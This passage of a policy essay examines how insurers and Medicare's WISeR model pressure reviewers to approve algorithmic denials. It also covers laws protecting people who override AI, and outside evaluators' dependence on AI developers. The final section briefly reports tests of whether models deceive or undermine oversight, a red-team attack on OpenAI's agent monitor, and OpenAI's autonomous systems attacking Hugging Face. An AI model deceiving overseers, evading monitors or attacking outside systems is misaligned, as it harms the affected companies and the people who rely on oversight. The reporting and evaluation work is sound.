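One percent of a predicted 16.6-day stay is about four hours. The target applied overall, so an employee could presumably let one patient stay longer if others left early, but not by much. Suppose she handles 50 patients with predicted stays of 16 days each, or 800 days in total. A 1% margin gives her eight extra days for all 50, and one patient with an infection could use them up.

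Such a target also makes it harder to tell whether the software works well. If employees end coverage close to the predicted day, the prediction will look accurate even for patients who needed another week.

### What UnitedHealth disputes

In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The insurer had covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections of the nH Predict algorithm, whether or not a patient needed more care.

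Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson called it a guide to the help a patient may need and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit, told Louisville Public Media (2023) that it keeps a "human in the loop" and that only physician medical directors make adverse decisions.

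These replies don't contradict the reported target. A physician can sign every denial while the target applies to the care coordinators, who deal with patients and nursing facilities and make recommendations. By the time the physician opens the file, it may already contain a predicted discharge date and a matching recommendation from the coordinator. A law that protects only the physician's decision would not address the pressure on coordinators.

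The lawsuit's best-known number doesn't establish how often the software was wrong. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals, which many news reports have presented as the software's error rate, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 patients with denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far lower. It could also be high, because very sick patients may be unable to appeal.

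In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This category includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth has told the court that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict, so the software can't explain increases there. But the staff also found that the denial rate for nursing facilities, where naviHealth does use it, was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and procedures along with its software, so it's unclear which of them contributed to this increase.

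### The Lokken lawsuit in late 2026

The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Federal law overrode several of the families' state-law claims, but the judge let them pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. They survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much a physician has to do before a decision counts as the physician's own.

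The families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth could produce the best evidence so far about pressure on reviewers. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth had offered only documents about medical directors involved in nursing facility claims. The documents must go back to November 2017, so the families can compare the incentives before and after the software was introduced. UnitedHealth must also disclose any savings it projected when it bought naviHealth, but not the software's code or data.

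The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families oppose this in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), arguing that UnitedHealth has known since 2023 that they claim to have overpaid for their insurance.

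### Cigna's PxDx and signing in batches

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system reviews claims for care that patients have already had. The software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on the list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim joins a batch of proposed denials, and a company doctor signs the whole batch.

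Former employees, speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds. According to Becker's summary of the investigation, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months.

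Cigna replied that PxDx is not AI and that it covers routine claims. The first point seems fair, since matching codes against a list needs no machine learning. But whether PxDx is AI doesn't affect whether a doctor exercised any judgment, and an insurer could use the same batch process for the output of a far more advanced system.

The second point is stronger, because spending five minutes of a doctor's time on a cheap blood test may be wasteful. Cigna also said that the denials shouldn't leave patients with costs. But ProPublica reporter Maya Miller said in an interview carried by OPB that patients often sign forms accepting responsibility for a bill their insurer won't pay. If the claims are too minor for a doctor to examine, Cigna could openly let the software deny them where the law allows, rather than have a doctor sign the denials, which suggests that someone examined the claims.

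Pressure to work fast also affected Cigna doctors who reviewed cases individually, without an algorithm. Debby Day, a former medical director, told ProPublica that she researched guidelines and read patients' records before deciding, and so cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. Nurses had already written denials that a doctor could paste in before moving on, which Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called "click and close". Because Cigna counted closed cases, doctors who worked carefully looked slow by comparison.

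### WISeR pays contractors for denials

In January 2026 the US government began an experiment that ties the income of reviewers' employers even more directly to denials. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care itself. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, private technology companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. The model is due to run until the end of 2031.

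CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the companies earn money. For each denial of prior authorisation that stands, a company receives

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area gets the service. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that companies don't get credit for savings Medicare was already making. The multiplier q depends on a quality score and can be 100%, 95% or 90%. For a service that typically costs $4,000 and has a discount of 5%, the possible payments are as follows.

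| Outcome of the request | Payment to the company |
|---|---|
| Approved | $0 |
| Denied, with the best quality score | $950 |
| Denied, with the worst quality score | $855 |
| Denied, then reversed on resubmission or appeal | $0, after repaying anything already received |

The quality score therefore does little to prevent unjustified denials. A company that falls from the best band to the worst loses $95 on a denial that still earns it $855.

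The companies that normally process Medicare claims have no such incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). They already handled prior authorisation for a short list of services, and the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) credits those programmes with significant reductions in spending. Medicare could evidently save money this way without paying the reviewer a share of the savings.

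### The safeguards in WISeR

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful denials. A licensed clinician must review every denial of prior authorisation and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Clinicians must also review claims from doctors who skip prior authorisation. But a company can dismiss a request with missing or invalid information without medical review, though it earns nothing for doing so. Medicare also automatically denies a claim if the provider sends no records within 45 days.

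A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The company pays for each new review but gets at most one payment, so careless denials can be expensive. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

The appeal process is of limited use because a refusal of prior authorisation can't itself be formally appealed to Medicare. The doctor must first provide the service anyway, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no formal appeal and the company keeps its payment. Resubmissions and discussions with a clinician are available earlier, but the same company handles them.

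Repaying the money after a reversal also removes the reward without adding a penalty. Let W be the payment for a denial, s the chance that someone reverses it, and k the average cost of handling the resubmissions and appeals that follow. Leaving aside audits and possible expulsion, the company gains from a wrongful denial when

(1 − s) × W > k

If the company denies a $950 request and the denial has an 80% chance of being reversed, it still saves an average of $190 in payments. If the extra handling costs $100 on average, the company ends up with $90 more than if it had approved the request.

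This incentive applies to the company but not necessarily to its clinicians. CMS's guide sets only the company's pay, and individual reviewers might earn flat salaries. But the company chooses and manages those reviewers, and it loses potential income whenever one of them overrides a denial.

Doctors and other providers can be exempted from the reviews, but only if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved. The exemption reduces their burden but creates another conflict of interest, because the company that decides on requests can earn nothing from a provider's requests once the exemption begins. However, the company also saves the cost of reviewing requests that it would mostly have approved.

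### Early results from WISeR

WISeR has already drawn complaints, and there is some early evidence that it reduces the use of the services it targets. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported in June that doctors and patients were describing the trial as "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for government records and has published about 1,800 pages of them. EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) argues that the first batch shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses the second batch to call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

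*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from the second batch in which CMS warned four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. Both companies blamed startup problems and said they had since fixed most or all of them.

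These backlogs are poor evidence that the payment formula distorts decisions, because a company earns nothing by failing to send a letter. A warning to Virtix Health in Washington is more relevant. CMS told the company that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The published records contain no written reply from Virtix, and Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. But an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

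In the first study of WISeR's effects, published in JAMA in October, Neprash and Barnett compared the six participating states with others over the programme's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the findings. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the programme didn't change significantly, so a general fall in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

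The study shows that WISeR reduced the use of these services, but not whether patients were better off without them. Many of the missing procedures may have been wasteful, since Medicare chose these services because it considered them prone to waste. Others may have been useful to particular patients, or delayed past the end of June. The totals also don't distinguish denials from cases in which a doctor decided that requesting approval wasn't worth the trouble. Judging the reviewers would require rechecking the requests they refused.

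WISeR may not last in its present form. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, but a House committee had already approved a spending bill that would end its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary law now funding the government expires on 11 December.

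### State laws on who may deny care

Several states have responded to automated denials by specifying who must make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

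According to Khan, a 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Khan describes Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny benefits. The ban applies even if software makes only part of the decision, but insurers can still use software for administrative support and fraud detection.

California's wording is the most useful for a reviewer who wants to do the job properly, because it specifies what she has to consider. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file clearly hasn't considered the patients' medical histories. The reach of the Texas ban, which looks stronger, depends on what counts as administrative support. An insurer could argue that software only sorted the claims and that a doctor denied them, which is close to how UnitedHealth and Humana describe their decisions.

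Federal Medicare law overrode several state-law claims in the Lokken case, so state rules on clinician review may not protect people in Medicare Advantage plans either, where insurers used nH Predict.

### What a required signature changes

Cigna's PxDx system shows that a required signature can achieve very little. In 2022, many states already expected medical directors to examine patients' files, and doctors signed Cigna's denials. Dave Jones, California's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review lasting seconds complying with the state's law. But apparently nobody outside the company was checking how long the doctors took.

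A rule that only requires human involvement may help a deployer avoid scrutiny. Khan warns that in practice "even a cursory review can become an escape clause", because under some bills a business that has a person review a healthcare document no longer has to disclose that it used AI.

Requiring doctors to read the file would matter more, partly because it would make denials expensive. If a reviewing doctor costs an insurer $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs five cents, so denying even a $10 claim saves money. A five-minute review costs $12.50, so paying that claim would be cheaper. For a $10,000 stay in a nursing facility, however, the cost of the review is trivial, and the reviewer's pay, targets and job security matter much more than how long the review takes.

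The clinician's signature does give patients something to enforce. The families in the Lokken case can demand UnitedHealth's records on pay and discipline only because the company had promised that clinicians would decide. Without that promise, their contract claims would probably have failed. A named doctor, unlike software, can also lose a licence or testify about how the work was done. But this protection is slow. Lokken's family sued in 2023, after he had died, and won't get a trial before late 2027.

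All of this evidence comes from individual companies, and much of it from former employees or people suing them. It shows that a signature doesn't guarantee a review, but not how often a clinician's review prevents a wrongful denial. A difference-in-differences study of the new state laws could help to answer that. It would compare how often independent doctors disagree with denials in plans that a law covers and in plans that it doesn't, before and after the law takes effect. If the difference between the two groups didn't change, clinicians would be signing denials under the law without exercising much more judgment.

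## Laws that protect people who override AI

California and other states now require that a clinician make certain coverage decisions, but this doesn't stop an employer from punishing the clinician for what she decides. A law that protects her must specify which people it covers, which act it protects, which punishments it bans, who must prove the employer's motive, and who enforces it.

Few laws try to protect people who override AI. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who oversee automated decisions about gig workers. The EU's AI Act gives overseers powers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data protection officers, an older kind of internal checker. The closest American texts are two bills, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) and California's AB 2575, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2026.

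| Text | Whom it covers | Act it protects | Punishments it bans | Who must prove the motive | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Staff who oversee automated decisions about platform workers | Doing that job, including overriding | Dismissal, discipline, other adverse treatment | Left to national law | National courts and authorities |
| AI Act | Overseers of high-risk systems | None | None | Not applicable | Regulators, against the deployer |
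| GDPR | Data protection officers | Performing their tasks | Dismissal and penalties | Left to national law | National courts, data protection authorities |
| Right to Override Act (bill) | Health professionals, including insurers' reviewers | Overriding | Almost anything that leaves the worker worse off | The employer, once the worker shows a link | Labor Department, state attorneys general, the worker |
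| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Workers who provide direct patient care | Overriding or relying on the output | Retaliation based "solely" on that act | Not specified | State Labor Commissioner |

### Overseers at gig platforms

Ride-hailing and food delivery companies use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires them to employ enough people to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects the overseers from dismissal, discipline or "other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

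The requirement to have enough staff is unusual, and it is useful because a reviewer who is protected from dismissal may still be too overworked to have time to disagree with the software. But the directive sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so national authorities will have to decide what counts as enough staff.

The protection also covers only the people a platform puts in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Another part of Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and Article 11 lets the worker discuss that decision with a contact person at the company. The contact person must have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't mention protection from dismissal. A platform could argue that only a small evaluation team has special protection, and that the staff who handle individual complaints have to rely on ordinary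 employment law.

If a platform dismisses a courier who has used her rights under the directive, and she can point to facts suggesting that this was the reason, the platform must prove that it had a different one. This rule covers drivers, couriers and others who perform platform work. The directive has no equivalent for the platform's own overseers, although a country can add one.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. If a country missed that deadline, an overseer at a private company there generally can't sue under the directive itself, because directives bind governments and not private employers.

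### The AI Act's silence about the overseer's job

The AI Act covers many more workplaces. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A deployer that ignores Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

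Neither article mentions dismissal, pay or discipline. One could argue that a person who loses her job for overriding the software never really had authority over it. A regulator might accept that argument against a deployer that routinely punishes overrides. But any fine would go to the state, and the Act gives the overseer no right to get her job back.

The Act extends EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of it. That law is fairly strong, since it makes the employer justify any punishment of the person who reported and counts a failure to renew a temporary contract as possible retaliation. However, an override isn't a report, because a clinician who rejects a recommendation and opens the next file hasn't accused anyone of breaking the law. To gain protection, she would have to make a formal complaint, which many people would find harder than quietly giving the right answer.

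The oversight duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The older model of the data protection officer

Since 2018, the GDPR has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, often an employee, to check whether they handle personal data lawfully. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not have other duties that create a conflict of interest.

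In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how far this protection goes in a case about the German company Leistritz. Leistritz had dismissed its data protection officer within six months of the appointment, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. The court said that the GDPR forbids dismissals for reasons connected with the officer's tasks. German law goes further and allows dismissal only for a serious reason. The court accepted the stricter rule, provided that employers can still dismiss an officer who lacks the skills or fails to do the job.

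If the law forbids only dismissals for overriding an AI, a deployer can dismiss an overseer in a reorganisation and deny that her overrides had anything to do with it. A law that requires a serious reason for any dismissal makes the deployer justify its decision whatever the motive, but it also makes careless overseers harder to remove.

The rest of the model is difficult to copy. A company usually has one data protection officer, who can report to top management. An insurer with hundreds of reviewers can't arrange that for each of them, and most of them handle individual cases that a board wouldn't want to hear about.

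### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate bill in October 2025. It is the most detailed attempt so far to protect overseers, though only in health care. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the AI system's output, and requires employers to let professionals override the system when they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It explicitly covers people who decide on prior authorisation or coverage for a health plan, so it would protect the insurer's clinician. It also covers doctors who may treat patients at a hospital but aren't its employees.

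The banned punishments include dismissal, demotion, a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review, unsuitable duties, and denial of a promotion or pay rise. The list ends with any "action or inaction" that leaves the professional materially worse off. The federal law on aircraft certifiers is much less specific.

The bill would also make it easier for workers to prove their case. Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the burden of proof in an aviation whistleblower law. The worker has to show that her override contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her without the override. The bill applies this rule only to complaints to the department and sets no rule for workers who go straight to court.

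The department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for a repeated one. In a lawsuit, a worker could win up to three times her losses plus between $5,000 and $20,000 for each punishment. A court could also put her back in her job during the case. The bill would stop employers from forcing such claims into private arbitration.

Under the bill, a professional who harms a patient by overriding a correct AI recommendation could still face a malpractice claim. This seems right, since an override can be as careless as an approval.

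### Who may see the override records

Any system that records who overrides an AI also lets an employer identify the reviewers who disagree with it most, without having to threaten anyone. NaviHealth could hardly have enforced its reported 1% target without such records.

The U.S. Senate bill would require employers to have a policy that prohibits sharing data about how often a particular professional, or an identifiable group, follows or departs from the system's outputs. The bill makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions on their own care and for legal proceedings. Employers could still review how well the system performs.

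The bill's weak point is the word "sharing". It doesn't stop an employer from collecting the data, and it leaves unclear whether a supervisor opening a dashboard counts as sharing. If the rule covers only transfers to other organisations, the person most likely to punish an override could still see the data.

A broad reading creates a different problem, because it restricts the records of individual decisions that an outside body would need to check clinicians' work. An outsider could use those records to discover, for example, that a doctor was approving fifty denials in ten seconds. The exception for legal proceedings might not cover routine back-checks like those that engineering colleges did on Gujarat's pollution auditors. A better rule would keep individual override rates from the employer's managers but let an independent checker see them.

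### AB 2575 and the September veto

California came closer than Congress to enacting such a protection. AB 2575 passed both houses of the legislature in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a bill tracker's record that includes the final text, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*.

Newsom signed several other labour bills on the same day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that both of the vetoed bills would have protected health workers. One that he signed, AB 1979, addresses a similar issue. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes it as requiring licensed professionals, not AI, to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. *California’s nation-leading AI framework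 just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents it as letting doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment. So, much like the AI Act, California has given professionals authority over the software without a specific rule against punishing them for using that authority.

AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against a worker "based solely on" her override of a clinical decision support system, meaning AI that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The word "solely" would have made retaliation hard to prove. If a nurse had arrived late twice, a hospital that wanted to punish her for overrides could have said that the lateness was part of the reason, and the Labor Commissioner could have considered that explanation. Under the Senate bill's test, the nurse would only have to show that the override contributed to the punishment.

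The Californian bill was otherwise well designed. Workers still had to follow their employer's written policies, but not a policy of accepting whatever the software recommended. Without that exception, a hospital could have banned overrides and then disciplined nurses for breaking the ban. The bill also covered workers who relied on the software. But since it applied only to direct patient care, it probably wouldn't have covered a clinician who reviews files for an insurer.

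### What unions and hospitals argued

The bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to opaque or biased systems, and that the workers then risk being blamed when a recommendation is wrong. The California Nurses Association added that these tools now influence discharge plans, measures of how sick patients are, and nurses' workloads. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) records these arguments alongside those of a large coalition of opponents, including hospitals, health plans and the state's main doctors' association.

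The opponents said the bill was too broad and would burden tools that had worked for years, such as medication safety alerts. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and two other groups worried that it would cover note-taking and scheduling software.

These were reasonable complaints about the April version, which also required detailed disclosures about each system. The University of California estimated its costs at about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing systems and getting data from their suppliers. But the final text in GovBuddy has no disclosure rules, and it excludes appointment booking, reminders and payment processing when these don't need a professional licence. It mostly consists of the ban on retaliation and a rule about liability. The state expected the Labor Commissioner to spend a little over $300,000 a year enforcing the ban.

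The California Hospital Association also objected that the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill's effect. Workers still had to meet the normal standard of care, and a hospital could have given a failure to meet it as its reason for discipline. But when the override was itself the mistake, a hospital can't easily discipline a worker for the mistake without also disciplining her for the override. The bill left the Commissioner to decide such cases individually.

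National Nurses United also exaggerated when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. California already protects staff at health facilities who complain about unsafe care, and presumes retaliation if the facility knew of the complaint and punishes them within 120 days. A nurse who reports the software as dangerous therefore has some protection, though a nurse who only overrides it is in a weaker position, as in the EU.

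### Discipline by software

An employer can also use AI to decide which overseers to punish. SB 947, which Newsom signed, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

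Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". An earlier edition of Johnson's article, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), reports that during the legislative process the 2026 version lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and its coverage of contractors.

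SB 947 helps an overseer when the software uses inaccurate data, for example if it counts her sick leave as idle time. It helps much less when the data is accurate but the performance target is bad. Where overrides take longer than approvals, a careful reviewer closes fewer files, and a manager can check the log, confirm the number and dismiss her. The manager is also an overseer here, because the automated decision needs the manager's approval, and the manager's own boss may want the dismissal to go through.

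An earlier version of SB 1011, the California bill on critical infrastructure, would have banned metrics that push workers to approve. That ban was removed, and none of the worker protections in the governor's announcement of 30 September replaces it.

### Can a deployer blame the person who failed to override?

When an AI's wrong output harms a patient, the developer or the hospital may argue that the real cause was the professional who should have caught it. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, meaning a later event that completely breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. If a court accepts the argument, whoever made the earlier mistake owes nothing. California forbids defendants to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it hasn't forbidden them to argue that the professional was a superseding cause.

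AB 2575 would have done so, while still letting a defendant argue that the professional shared the blame or that the defendant had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving clear warnings about the system's limits. Suppose a patient's damages are $1 million, and a jury finds the developer 60% responsible and an independent doctor 40%. Leaving aside California's rules on paying for another party's share, the developer would owe $600,000, or nothing if a superseding-cause defence succeeded.

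The defence might often fail anyway, because a mistake that is easy to foresee usually doesn't break the chain of causation, and a busy doctor missing a software error is very easy to foresee. The bill would also have changed less for nurses than people arguing about it suggest. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, so blaming its own nurse wouldn't save a hospital much in damages. The defence would be more useful to a software developer, or to a hospital whose doctors are independent, as many in California are.

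National Nurses United supported this part of the bill because it would stop developers and deployers from easily evading accountability. The bill allowed blame to be divided, so a developer could still fairly argue that it doesn't control how hospitals use its product, and that a doctor who ignores an obvious error should bear most of the liability. Letting the developer escape liability completely would remove one of its reasons to fix the software. It would also make a human signature valuable to the developer even if the human had no time to check anything.

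The EU has gone further for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the victim because someone else's failure also contributed. The manufacturer can still try to recover part of the money from that person or their employer, where national law allows.

An overseer's employer can penalize her for overriding an AI, while a court can hold her responsible for failing to override it. She therefore needs both a ban on retaliation and limits on her liability.

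### Punishments that are hard to prove

Even the Senate bill, which bans a long list of punishments, helps only a worker who can connect one of them to her overrides. Suppose a clinician loses a $10,000 pay rise for overriding and has a 10% chance of winning a case about it. The most she could receive is three times her loss plus $20,000, or $50,000. Her claim is therefore worth $5,000 on average, so half of the loss still discourages her from overriding, before she counts the years of stress.

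Contract work makes retaliation harder to prove. Suppose an insurer renews the contracts of 18 of the 20 reviewers who override the AI least and 16 of the 20 who override it most. The second group loses work at twice the rate, but the difference is two people and could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 reviewers in each group, the same rates would be very strong evidence of a pattern. A regulator that combined records from many employers might find a pattern that no single reviewer could, but it would need access to override data, and each reviewer would still have to prove her own case.

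A ban on retaliation doesn't cover pressure that punishes no one. If an insurer gives a strict reviewer only easy files at the same pay, she has lost nothing and has no claim, but she no longer reviews the cases where her judgment mattered. The ban also doesn't cover productivity targets or override paperwork that apply to everyone. The directive's requirement for enough staff and the metrics ban dropped from SB 1011 come closer to covering these pressures, because they regulate how the deployer organises the work, whatever its motives.

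## Outside evaluators who depend on AI developers for access

A ban on retaliation protects people who could lose their jobs. Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually don't work for the companies that develop those models, and some take no money from them. But a developer can still punish honest criticism by giving the evaluator less access to its next model.

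### What evaluators need from a developer

OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long GPT-5 could work on its own, whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight, whether it could help plan laboratory work, and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators also test a company's safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes how one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Evaluators are something like gatekeepers, because governments, customers and the public rely on their opinions, but a developer can usually release a model whatever they conclude.

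Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing must begin before a model is finished, because a company may use the model internally long before releasing it. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, much earlier than outside evaluators usually test a model. Anyone can test a model after its release, but finding such problems earlier requires unreleased models, training records, the model's written reasoning and conversations with staff, which only the developer can provide.

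Depending on developers for access is different from depending on them for pay. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could probably pay for its own use of public models, but donors' money can't buy it access to unreleased ones.

Depending on a developer for access can sway even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public. Suppose an evaluator expects to publish 20 useful reports if a developer keeps giving it access, and thinks one harsh sentence adds a 5% risk of losing that access. Including the sentence would then reduce the expected number of future reports by one, so softening it may look like the responsible choice.

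METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer this option and made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

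Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, and it would be a bias only if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak. It is more worrying that a company could leave the pilot silently. Four companies completed it, but readers can't know whether a fifth began, disliked where it was going and left.

### Too little time to test o3

A developer also decides how long an evaluator can test a model before its release. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test it than to test o1, an earlier model. METR expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI added that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates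 for release. This does not show whether the assessors had enough time to test them.

Short tests tend to favour the developer, because an evaluator who runs out of time misses abilities. If each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, five days will reveal it 41% of the time and twenty days 88% of the time. A short test matters even if OpenAI didn't want METR to miss anything, since competition with other developers is enough to explain a rushed release.

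### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

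METR's first assessment under closer access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units by which developers bill for model use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it.

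Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is believable, since a report on what speeds up AI research is bound to contain information useful to rivals. But redactions limited to one kind of information can still remove most of the evidence on a particular subject. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in a different Anthropic report justified on balance.

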